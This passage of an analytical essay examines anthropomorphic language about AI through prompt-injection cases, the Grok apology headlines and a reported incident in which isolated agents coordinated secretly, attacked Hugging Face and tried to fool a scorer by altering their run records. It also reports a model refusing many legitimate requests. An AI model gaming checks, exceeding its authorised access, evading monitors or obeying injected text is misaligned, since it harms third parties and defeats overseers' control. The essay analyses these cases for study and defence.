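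If the comparison holds, a plausible story will work better than a blunt order, and attackers will copy methods that work on people. The comparison is wrong when models fail in ways that people don't. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of OpenAI's own tests, in which a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive, where a human assistant would at least have asked first.

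*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* uses a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. A drive-through worker wouldn't empty the cash drawer if a customer slipped the request into a burger order. The essay attributes this to a sense of what is normal in the job and a habit of pausing when something feels wrong, which models lack. It calls models "far more gullible than people", though it also asks readers to "forgive the anthropomorphizing" when it puts "know" in quotation marks. It concedes that people can be tricked too, citing a caller in the 1990s and 2000s who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

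| Description | What it predicts | Defence it suggests | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text can take control wherever software joins it to instructions | Keep commands and data apart | English has no grammar that separates them, and false data can do harm without any command |
| Confusable deputy | The damage can extend to anything the system has permission to do | Remove privileges, add fixed safeguards and monitor | Some jobs require the power that the attacker wants to use |
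| Social engineering | Plausible pretexts work better than blunt orders | Train the model and limit it as an employer limits staff | Models also fail on text that would fool nobody |

### Who has to fix it

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, objects to the comparison. It argues that scammers exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can repair its models. According to the article, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least implies that the failures are acceptable because people get fooled too.

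Shadwell and Spânu don't mention this criticism, but their later post supports a reply. If nobody can reliably recognise a lie, a company that waits for a perfect fix leaves its users exposed. Companies should assume that some attacks will succeed and build their products so that those attacks do little harm. That makes the company responsible, just as an employer is responsible if a clerk can refund any amount to anyone who asks.

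The reply works for the refund cap but less well for OpenAI's advice that users keep agents logged out of accounts where possible, give narrow instructions, and check each confirmation request carefully. If a user in a hurry approves a bad transmission, she is the weak link again, and The Decoder's complaint applies. The objection is therefore stronger against how OpenAI divides the work between itself and its users than against the term "social engineering", since someone could use that term and still demand that the company do all the work.

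The Decoder is also right that the flaw is technical, but the human comparison can still be accurate, because attackers can exploit a technical weakness with a con artist's methods.

### Two descriptions, much the same advice

David C and OpenAI disagree about how far to describe the model in human terms, but both tell engineers to limit what a misled system can do. David C wants safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human worker would need in the same position, then building them. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, prefer the vocabulary of malware and describe an attack as a campaign of seven steps, in which prompt injection only gets the attacker in. They also advise engineers to assume this will happen and restrict what the agent may do next.

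They agree because none of them expects the model to resist every attempt, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each request for an undeserved refund has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. Someone who makes 100 requests then has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). If further training halves the success rate, the chance is still about 39%. A cap on each refund limits the firm's loss without changing these probabilities. At the original rate, the attacker can expect one success in 100 requests, which costs the firm up to £50 with a £50 cap, or up to £5,000 with a £5,000 cap.

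A human clerk would probably become suspicious of the same caller long before the hundredth request, but a model that handles each request in a separate run has no memory of the earlier ones. David C recommends keeping detailed logs and investigating failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. The customer-service comparison could lead an engineer to overlook the need for this monitoring, since she might assume the model remembers earlier requests as a worker would.

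### Where the choice of words would change a decision

A bank considering an agent to pay invoices from its email would get different advice from the two sides. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the UK agency later urged sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls. OpenAI aims for users to trust its browser agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and Shadwell and Spânu expect that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person. On that view, the bank can give the agent more responsibility as it improves.

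The disagreement is about how far to rely on training. OpenAI has trained one model to invent attacks and keeps retraining its browser agent on those that succeed. If the agent is like an employee, this is staff training, and more of it should help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which training on more attacks gave worse results. Researchers retrained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks collected by two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. At worst, unfamiliar attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers found the same pattern in three of their four comparisons.

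The test was small, and the researchers chose tasks they already knew to be vulnerable. They think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few attacks. When they rewarded the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite an attack about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. Training can help a great deal if it teaches a general rule, but it still leaves a risk that a bank would have to address some other way.

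In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied models' internal activity to find out why prompt injection works. They placed identical web text inside each kind of marker that sets apart the user's text, tool output and the model's own reasoning, then trained a probe on the internal activity to measure the markers' effect. When they put an entire harmless conversation about gardening inside the user's markers, the probe still classified the passages of model reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, so how the text sounded outweighed its label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe showed the least confusion of this kind and 70% where it showed the most.

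This is the best evidence so far that a hidden instruction can mislead a model about who is speaking, and so that a model can be "tricked" in the narrow sense. But Ye and colleagues found that the marker and the style of the text affect the same internal feature, so the model may represent only what kind of text it is reading, not who wrote it. It would then have no belief about the author that could be wrong. On either interpretation, an engineer shouldn't rely on the markers as a security boundary. Ye and colleagues also argue that current training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks, which would explain why skilled human testers still defeat models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests.

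If prompt injection were simply social engineering, a model that resists con artists should also resist injected commands. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated scammers who messaged agents that controlled a user's money and accounts. In a second condition, the scammers also injected instructions. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded in the Chinese-language tests.

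| Model | Social engineering alone | With injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with an added safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

Eight of the 11 models became easier to attack when the scammers added injected instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 became harder to attack, apparently because the injected text made it more cautious about the whole conversation. The researchers conclude that resisting scams and resisting injected instructions are independent abilities. That is too strong, because the models' success rates with and without the instructions have a correlation of about 0.65, though some correlation is inevitable because both conditions include the scam. Still, a bank that tested GPT-5.4 only against scams without injected instructions would badly underestimate its risk.

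The same experiment supports building checks into the system rather than trusting the model's judgement. Attacks succeeded far more often when the agents could not check a claim, for example by calling a relative of the user. Even when they could check, the agents verified an average of only about 14.5% of the points they should have. Some claimed to have called the police but had not used any tool. A firm could make the check a fixed condition of payment instead of leaving it to the model. Relying on caution alone has a drawback, because GPT-5.4 also refused 45% of legitimate requests.

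The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that training models to rank instructions by source reduces the risk of prompt injection without removing it. Processing outside text in a separate context is effective, but makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources.

The recruiter's engineer could build such a system. The model would read the CV and only fill in a form with the applicant's qualifications and years of experience. An ordinary program would then compare the form with the job's requirements and draw up the interview list. A hidden instruction to approve the applicant would have no direct effect, because the form has no field for approval. The applicant could instead hide an instruction to enter ten years of experience, but the engineer could have the program reject any figure that the visible CV doesn't support. The firm would lose some of what it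 wanted from a language model, such as the ability to recognise a good candidate with an unusual career.

None of this would stop the applicant who invented five years as a site engineer. The model would copy his claim accurately into the form, and the program would apply the firm's rules to it correctly. The comparison with social engineering is more useful in his case, because it suggests phoning the employer, as the firm would with a paper CV.

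## Two incidents reported in human terms

People who learn about AI failures from the news depend on the reporter's words because, unlike an engineer, they can't test the system to check the description. Two incidents that made headlines in 2026, one involving a chatbot and the other a large group of agents, led critics to complain that journalists and commentators had described software as if it were a person.

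### The apology that a user requested

Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. A user of the social network X asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026). Grok output a letter addressed to "Dear Community" and signed "Grok". It began "I deeply regret", described an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, and blamed the incident on "a failure in safeguards". It ended with the claim that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

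xAI itself had announced no such thing. Its only official response, the newsletter User Mag reported, was an automatic reply to press emails: "Legacy media lies." Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, traces what happened next. Reuters had received this reply, and its journalists apparently took Grok's post for a fuller statement. They used it in their story and headline, which other newsrooms then adapted.

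| Outlet | Wording | Who seems to be speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing' on X" | The chatbot |
| Newsweek | "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls" | The chatbot |
| CNBC | "Musk's Grok AI bot is fixing safeguard 'lapses'" | The chatbot, which also seems to be repairing itself |
| The Guardian | "xAI says it is working to improve systems after lapses in safeguards" | The company |

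Reuters, the only outlet Ball credits with a correction, later amended its story and headline. Readers of the original versions would have thought someone responsible had admitted the failure and started to fix it.

The Guardian's subheading is arguably the most misleading of the four lines, although it contains no human wording about the chatbot. All four depend on a mistake about where the text came from, and a ban on human verbs wouldn't have prevented it. The journalists had some excuse for the mistake. In July 2025, after Grok had produced a series of offensive posts, its account posted an apology for "horrific behavior". That apology did appear to be an official statement from xAI, according to *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

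The two apologies differ in their prompts, which most outlets left out. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentions in the text, but not in the headline, that a user had asked for an apology. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) makes clear that a user had requested the letter and that xAI had not commented. It still says that Grok "admitted" to generating the images, but the verb did less harm there because readers also learned how the letter came about.

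Ball says the letter had no information content because Grok can't investigate anything. That is slightly too strong, since a chatbot can repeat accurate details from its prompt or from posts its software retrieves. But the claim about a review at xAI needed information from inside the company, and there is no sign that Grok had any. Grok's posts also didn't express regret consistently. *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* points out that within 24 hours Grok had also output a post telling people to "deal with it".

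Parker Molloy, who collected several of the headlines in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, says such wording helps companies that would rather not answer for their products (quoted by Ball). She is right in this case, because readers saw "Grok apologizes" where they would otherwise have learned that xAI refused to comment.

A plainer version of "Grok apologized" would be "A user got Grok to write an apology, and xAI has not commented." To write that, a reporter has to find the prompt and ask the company for comment. "Grok apologized" reads as complete without either fact, so readers may not notice that they are missing.

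Lawyers have made a similar mistake. Early in 2026 the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of training its Gemini model on copyrighted books. Their complaint states that Gemini "confirmed" that it had learned about a novel by N.K. Jemisin from its training data. If an author accused of plagiarism admitted reading the book, that would be good evidence, because people usually know what they have read. Ball objects that a model has no access to its training data and so can't check. Long exact quotations would be better evidence, provided the system couldn't have looked them up.

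### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the result for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that errors in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As the San Francisco broadcaster KQED explains, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another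 company's servers.

Three days after the investigators' report came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay called "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes it as a story of three civilizations that rose and fell, in which two important agents are called Philip and Alexander after the kings of Macedon. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*, most people were working from this version of events. News outlets used similar language. One heading in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) is "They sacrificed their own".

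### The objections to Patel's account

The economist Christian Catalini replied that the model "did not want to escape" and that the agents did not want to sacrifice themselves. He told readers to look at the money instead. He argued that AI companies are in a race, and that anything that slows them down, including security, goes against their strongest incentive.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth worried that Patel's framing could distract people from OpenAI's lax isolation of the agents, and that some readers would conclude that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, the agents felt nothing. But on several theories of belief and desire, a system can want or believe something without being conscious, so his argument is a stronger objection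 to the word "felt" than to "wanted".

Others focused on the security failures. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, wrote that anthropomorphism protects OpenAI from scrutiny of its technical blunders and even wins the company admiration. Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer, objected to words such as "rogue" because they blur the difference between a system that acts autonomously and one that pursues a badly specified goal in a badly secured environment. Her criticism appears in an essay that the writer Venkatesh Rao produced with AI assistance.

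Catalini denies that the agents had the desires Patel described, while the complaint about distraction would stand even if they did.

### The case for human words

Patel defended himself in an addendum. He said that he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, and that he saw no value in avoiding the language of "intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behaviour that makes no sense without it. In *Just How Worried Should We Be About AI?*, a Wisdom of Crowds conversation recorded before the incident, the philosopher Henry Shevlin claimed that AI has a kind of agency.

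In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the programmer Sean Goedecke argues that we can predict agents better by treating them as broadly human-like. He accepts that we can also describe them as algorithms conditioned by training to act in certain ways. But agents divided themselves into planners and workers, helped others at no benefit to themselves, persuaded, argued and refused, and that description needs a new explanation for each of these social behaviours, while the expectation of human-like behaviour covers them all. He adds that this requires no claim about consciousness, since we can say that Hamlet wants justice even though Hamlet is only words on a page.

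This argument is reasonable, but an explanation that covers both cooperation and refusal can't predict either without an estimate of how common each should be. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that they did so even though they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A manager who asked 533 employees to help break into another company would probably get many more refusals. The human comparison was therefore a better guide to which behaviours occurred than to how common each was.

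Rao takes a position between the two sides. He thinks Patel starts from real similarities but then fills in details from a familiar kind of story rather than from the evidence. He also criticises the sceptics for treating the incident as an ordinary security failure, which is like describing an ant trail as a chemical spill because ants lay it with chemicals. He concludes that the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some degree organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented a final goal of their own.

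### Three disputed phrases in plain terms

Patel wrote that agents were "giddy with excitement". A plainer version is that agents that found the message board often wrote exclamations in their reasoning traces, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". This version is duller and omits that the discovery changed what the agents did next, though a writer can add that more than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours. Its advantage is that it makes no claim about feelings, which a model can express in text without having them. The evidence supports Patel's phrase as a description of the text but not of an experience. His speculation about a "human-subjective-week" of frustration has even less support, because nothing in a trace measures how long a week felt to an agent.

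The addendum also says that many agents "knowingly and strategically sacrificed themselves". In plain terms, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and the results gave other agents information about how to cheat. This description leaves out "knowingly", though the evidence supports that word fairly well. Some agents volunteered, and others took part after "recruiters" among the agents pressured them and discussed what they stood to lose. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score to lose and that the result "saves hundreds".

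The same message shows why "sacrificed themselves" is too strong. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left. The agent in question had also seen an answer that other agents had obtained by cheating, so by the group's own reasoning it would fail anyway. Some agents did crash or end their own runs, but they mainly risked a test result, which is much less than a soldier gives up when he dies for his unit. "Agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to help the others" keeps the part of the human description that the evidence supports.

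Patel called the agent that set up the main message board "the Philip of Macedon of this second AI civilization" (quoted by Rao). In plain terms, this agent started the board and passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent hundreds of assignments. The plain version omits the idea of an organisation that could do more than its members, which the evidence supports. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The agents also adopted rules, with names like HOLD and VETO, for managing the infrastructure they shared.

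"Organisation" would have conveyed all of this. "Civilization" suggests something large and lasting, whereas this board's activity had dropped sharply within five days. "Alexander", Patel's name for the second agent, suggests a ruler. That agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. It was an important coordinator, but most assignments came from elsewhere. Patel's argument about aliens supports words like "collaboration" and "motivation", but a reader can accept those words and still find "civilization" exaggerated.

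### A false belief about the scorer

In their own report, the investigators attribute a false belief to the agents, and that human wording is much harder to replace. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had broken into the target. Within hours of starting the board, the agents found a general way to work out the flags without breaking in. They could have submitted them and passed. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents incorrectly believed that the scorer would also read a record of each run to check how the agent had got its flag. OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check.

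For an interpretivist, saying that the agents believed in a check of this kind means roughly that their messages repeatedly described one and that they acted as they would if it existed. The belief also connects actions that otherwise look unrelated. Agents with working flags kept searching for a way to pass. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags, tried to alter the records of their own runs, and broke into Hugging Face to find out more about the scorer.

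Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the incident to students stealing an answer key, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents kept working on the problem after they had the answers, as students might well do if they thought the teacher would ask to see their working. Dooms writes that the agents simply operated within an inadequate system for scoring and detecting their actions. That explains why they had the opportunity to cheat, but not why they kept working.

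The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. They warned that it would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was analysing (quoted by Rao). This tendency may have made the agents look more impressive or better coordinated than they were. It matters less for the belief about the scorer, which appears in the agents' own messages and fits what they did. A representationalist would still want measurements of the models' internal activity.

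Rao suggests editing what an agent has written about its situation, much as researchers have edited reasoning traces, to see whether the agent then acts differently. Researchers could also tell some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their flags at once while the others kept altering records, someone who said the agents "believed" the scorer checked more than the flag could have predicted the difference.

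The agents got this belief from reading the published paper about ExploitGym. Nobody had tricked them into it, so it is fair to say that they thought something false, but not that they were tricked.

In another episode, which Rao recounts from OpenAI's report, one agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm. After a second agent posted "GO" with a deadline, the first wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. Like the hidden sentence in the applicant's CV, the message came from a source with no authority to approve anything. If the first agent took it for real permission, the message misled it about who could give permission. Saying that the second agent tricked the first would also require evidence that the second meant to mislead it.

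### Whether naming the agents excuses OpenAI

Goedecke answers the worry about responsibility by arguing that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without proving that interns lack minds. He is right that blaming the company doesn't require denying that the agents acted. But agents can't pay damages, nor can they lose their jobs or face prosecution as interns can. If readers shift some of the blame from OpenAI to its agents, nobody is held accountable for that share.

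California's lawsuit is a test of whether the transfer has to happen. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He said OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

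Yet Bonta also uses human words for the models. In the complaint, he writes that they "cheat on tasks" and "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and their lawyers contend that the chatbots pretend to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. The Iowa Attorney General's Office, by contrast, called the model behind the Hugging Face attack a "powerful tool" that OpenAI had let loose by managing a test badly. These state officials all blamed OpenAI, whether they described its models in human terms or as tools.

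The word "deceive" needs some care as evidence. In a summary of the METR investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Where they discussed altering their records, they were trying to get past the automated scorer. Bonta's allegation is compatible with this, because it isn't limited to the July attack and a monitor may itself be software. But a reader who takes "deceive" to mean that the agents lied to OpenAI's staff goes beyond what the investigators found.

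Describing the models as agents that plan may even strengthen the case against OpenAI. Leaving a security gap open is more careless if the company knows that its software looks for gaps. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If staff knew this at the time, they had good reason to expect similar behavior in July. The sentence "The agents had done this before" describes the agents as the ones who acted, and it also supports Bonta's claim that the behavior was foreseeable.

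A company can also spread responsibility without using human words for its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and he spoke of "misaligned model activity". Before the suit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to road improvements, seat belts and traffic laws. That comparison treats AI as a machine but makes safety the job of many people besides the manufacturer.

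The suit is weaker evidence about ordinary readers, because Bonta's lawyers were looking for someone to hold liable and human verbs were unlikely to distract them from OpenAI. Someone who sees only the headline of Bonk (2026), *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, may take "rogue" to mean that the company lost control through no fault of its own. Finding out how many readers interpret it this way would require an experiment.

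The verb matters as well as the subject. "The agents hacked Hugging Face" describes an act, and readers can still ask who let it happen. They have less reason to ask when they read "Grok apologized", because the verb implies that someone has already taken responsibility.

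## Studies of how AI is described and how readers respond

The critics' claim that human words mislead people about AI is partly a claim about readers, so researchers can test it. They can give two groups the same account, one in human wording and the other in mechanical wording, and compare what each group concludes. They can also count how often writers use human words for AI.

### How often journalists use human words

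Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, and two colleagues searched News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words from news articles in 20 countries. They looked for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "learns", "means", "needs" and "understands". These pairs were less common than earlier research and opinion pieces had led them to expect, according to Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*.

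Many of the pairs they did find didn't clearly describe AI as human either. AI can "need" something the way a car needs petrol, and "learn" has a technical meaning for people who build AI systems. Mackiewicz therefore treats human wording as a matter of degree.

*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) reports that 88% of news articles and 74% of abstracts from a leading conference on language technology describe AI in human terms. This and the previous result can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other, because the 88% includes articles with only one such description. If an article has 40 sentences about AI, and each has a 5% chance of containing human wording, the chance that at least one does is about 87% (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>).

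The Iowa State team also searched for only two names and one class of verb. Their count would leave out the headlines saying that Grok had apologized, and also "a user tricked ChatGPT", where the verb describes what the user did.

### How AnthroScore works

In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) measure how far a sentence's wording treats a system as human, without using a list of words to look for. They delete the system's name from the sentence and have a small language model predict what belongs in the gap. They then separately add up the probabilities of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", and of non-human ones, such as "it". The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the human total to the non-human total.

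"The applicant tricked the model", for example, becomes "The applicant tricked ___". Suppose, with invented numbers, that human pronouns have a total probability of 0.60 and non-human ones 0.03. The ratio is 20, so the score is about 3.0. If the totals for "The firm updated ___" were 0.02 and 0.40, the score would be about −3.0. A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A text's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

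Two members of the team checked the measure by judging 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they considered anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. The team then scored about 600,000 abstracts of computing and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and nearly 14,000 news headlines about such papers. The abstracts' scores rose over the years and were highest for papers about language models. Headlines scored higher than abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly.

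Most technical writing still used wording far from the kind used for people. In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, so "it" was typically about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun.

"Fool", "mislead" and "deceive" are among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences because writers usually apply them to people. This doesn't show that readers imagine a mind when they read about attacks that "fool" an algorithm. One writer's statement that large language models "don't actually think" also scores high because "think" normally goes with people, even though the writer is rejecting the human description.

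The score also depends on the scoring model's training text. If writers increasingly use human verbs with "it", a model trained on their text will predict "it" more often, and the same sentence will get a lower score. Cheng and colleagues accept that their figures therefore understate the amount of human wording. Other automatic methods are also imprecise. A classifier in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* (2025) scored 0.564 on a scale where 1 means finding every human description and flagging nothing else.

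Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also address the assumptions behind the words. According to Freire and colleagues' summary, they argue that thinking of models in human terms can influence which questions researchers ask, which benchmarks they build and which alternatives they overlook. For example, a team that thinks of a model as an exam candidate will probably give it exams written for people, and may never think to vary the punctuation in its questions.

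But Cheng and colleagues point out that instructions such as "Think step-by-step" improve models' performance on many tasks, so researchers who kept all human wording out of their prompts would get worse results.

### Trust and perceived ability

Nanna Inie and Emily Bender have tested part of the critics' case themselves. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between paired fictional products, such as two recommender systems or two apps for diagnosing illness. The researchers randomly assigned one product in each pair a short description in human terms and the other a short description in mechanical terms. Participants said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

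Participants chose the product with the human description in 51.0% of 4,985 choices about their own use, and in 50.9% of 4,968 choices about users in general. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so any average effect on these choices is probably small.

In the first round, people asked about their own use chose products described with words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", 56.5% of the time, which suggested that the words had an effect. The researchers then gave each kind of wording to different products, and the share for words for thinking fell to 49.8%. The recommender systems and personal assistants first described with those words were now described with another kind of human wording, and people still preferred the human descriptions. For drones, people in the first round preferred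 the mechanical descriptions. The product seems to have mattered more than the kind of human word.

The experiment is a limited test of trust. Participants had to choose one product, and some said they distrusted both and picked the one they thought was less bad. They also read fewer than 80 words about each product and never used it, so the result is weak evidence about people who have relied on a chatbot for months.

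Bender and Inie nevertheless wrote in January 2026 that human wording "promotes misplaced trust". Their own experiment doesn't support this as a general claim about descriptions. They have better evidence that wording affects how capable a system seems. In research they cite, people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". But people who think a system is highly capable may still not trust it with something important, such as their savings.

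Different human words may also have opposite effects on trust. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more emotions were slightly less likely to take it. The study didn't vary the wording, so it can't show that words caused either pattern. If words do have these effects, "the model knew" could increase trust while "the model felt" reduced it, and an average across all human words would hide both effects.

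### Who gets the blame

Grammar can affect how much people blame one another. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an experiment about a woman whose candle sets fire to a tablecloth. Readers blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled".

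Petersen and Almor looked for a similar effect with AI. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version used human terms: Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on "what it knew" and then "made an error". In the mechanical version, a company designed it to give accurate advice, and the dangerous advice "was generated". Students then rated each party's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100.

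| Average responsibility | Human wording | Mechanical wording |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Students' ratings of the AI's responsibility differed by about 0.02 standard deviations between the two versions. Those who read the human version held the company slightly more responsible, by about 0.12 standard deviations, which is the opposite of what critics fear.

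Petersen and Almor found effects only when they used a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI and didn't rely on averages, which are a bad summary of such unevenly spread ratings. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible after reading the version with human wording, while those with more experience did not. The human wording also led students to hold the company less responsible, but mainly the more experienced ones. This second result fits poorly with Petersen and Almor's prediction that inexperienced readers would be more easily affected.

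The two versions also differ in more than their human verbs. The mechanical version begins with the company creating the model and calls the data "the company's", so readers see the company acting more often. A writer could make these changes and still keep the human verbs.

In his dissertation, Petersen (2025) reports that describing AI as an agent can make readers hold it more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. He also tracked readers' eyes and found that, after such descriptions, they more easily processed sentences in which an AI was the subject of a verb normally used for living things. Eye movements don't depend on what readers will admit to believing, but easier reading may only mean that readers had got used to the phrasing.

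Results for robots are mixed too. Factory workers thought a robot more humanlike when they read that "Paul" waited patiently during the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5" was in idle mode. This effect didn't appear in a later experiment with technology students, which used somewhat different methods.

The clearest result on blame comes from a study of AI-generated art. In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait generated by an algorithm for $432,500, and much of the publicity credited the algorithm rather than the artists' collective that had used it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave about 320 people a similar story that described the AI either as an artist or as an artist's tool.

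People who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist who had created the algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the shifts were about 0.3 standard deviations for the AI, 0.35 for the technologist and 0.4 for the artist. When participants divided a prize or a fine, they likewise assigned less of the money to the artist and more to the technologist.

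This only partly supports the worry that human wording protects companies, because the wording protected the person who used the system but exposed the person who built it. If the recruiter's case works the same way, saying that the model "decided" to approve the applicant would help the recruiter's firm and hurt the model's developer.

In these experiments, people judged products, bad medical advice and a picture, and nobody in the stories set out to trick a system. Including someone who did could change the results, because readers would have another person to blame. Researchers could test this by telling one group that a job applicant "tricked the model into approving him" and another that he "used hidden text to make the system output 'approve'". They could ask both groups how much responsibility belongs to the applicant, the firm and the developer, and whether the same model will be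 warier of the next CV. The correct answer to the question about wariness is no, because the model's weights stay fixed, so the responses would show whether "tricked" misleads readers, not just whether it changes their opinions.

### Systems that talk like people

Inie and colleagues distinguish between describing a system in human terms and designing it to seem human. Much of the evidence that people trust humanlike machines is about design. Epstein and colleagues summarise driving-simulator experiments in which Waytz and others compared an ordinary car, a self-driving car, and a self-driving car with a human name and voice. The more humanlike people found the car, the more they trusted it. Inie and colleagues also describe an experiment in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong answers that a group of robots gave in a simple visual task.

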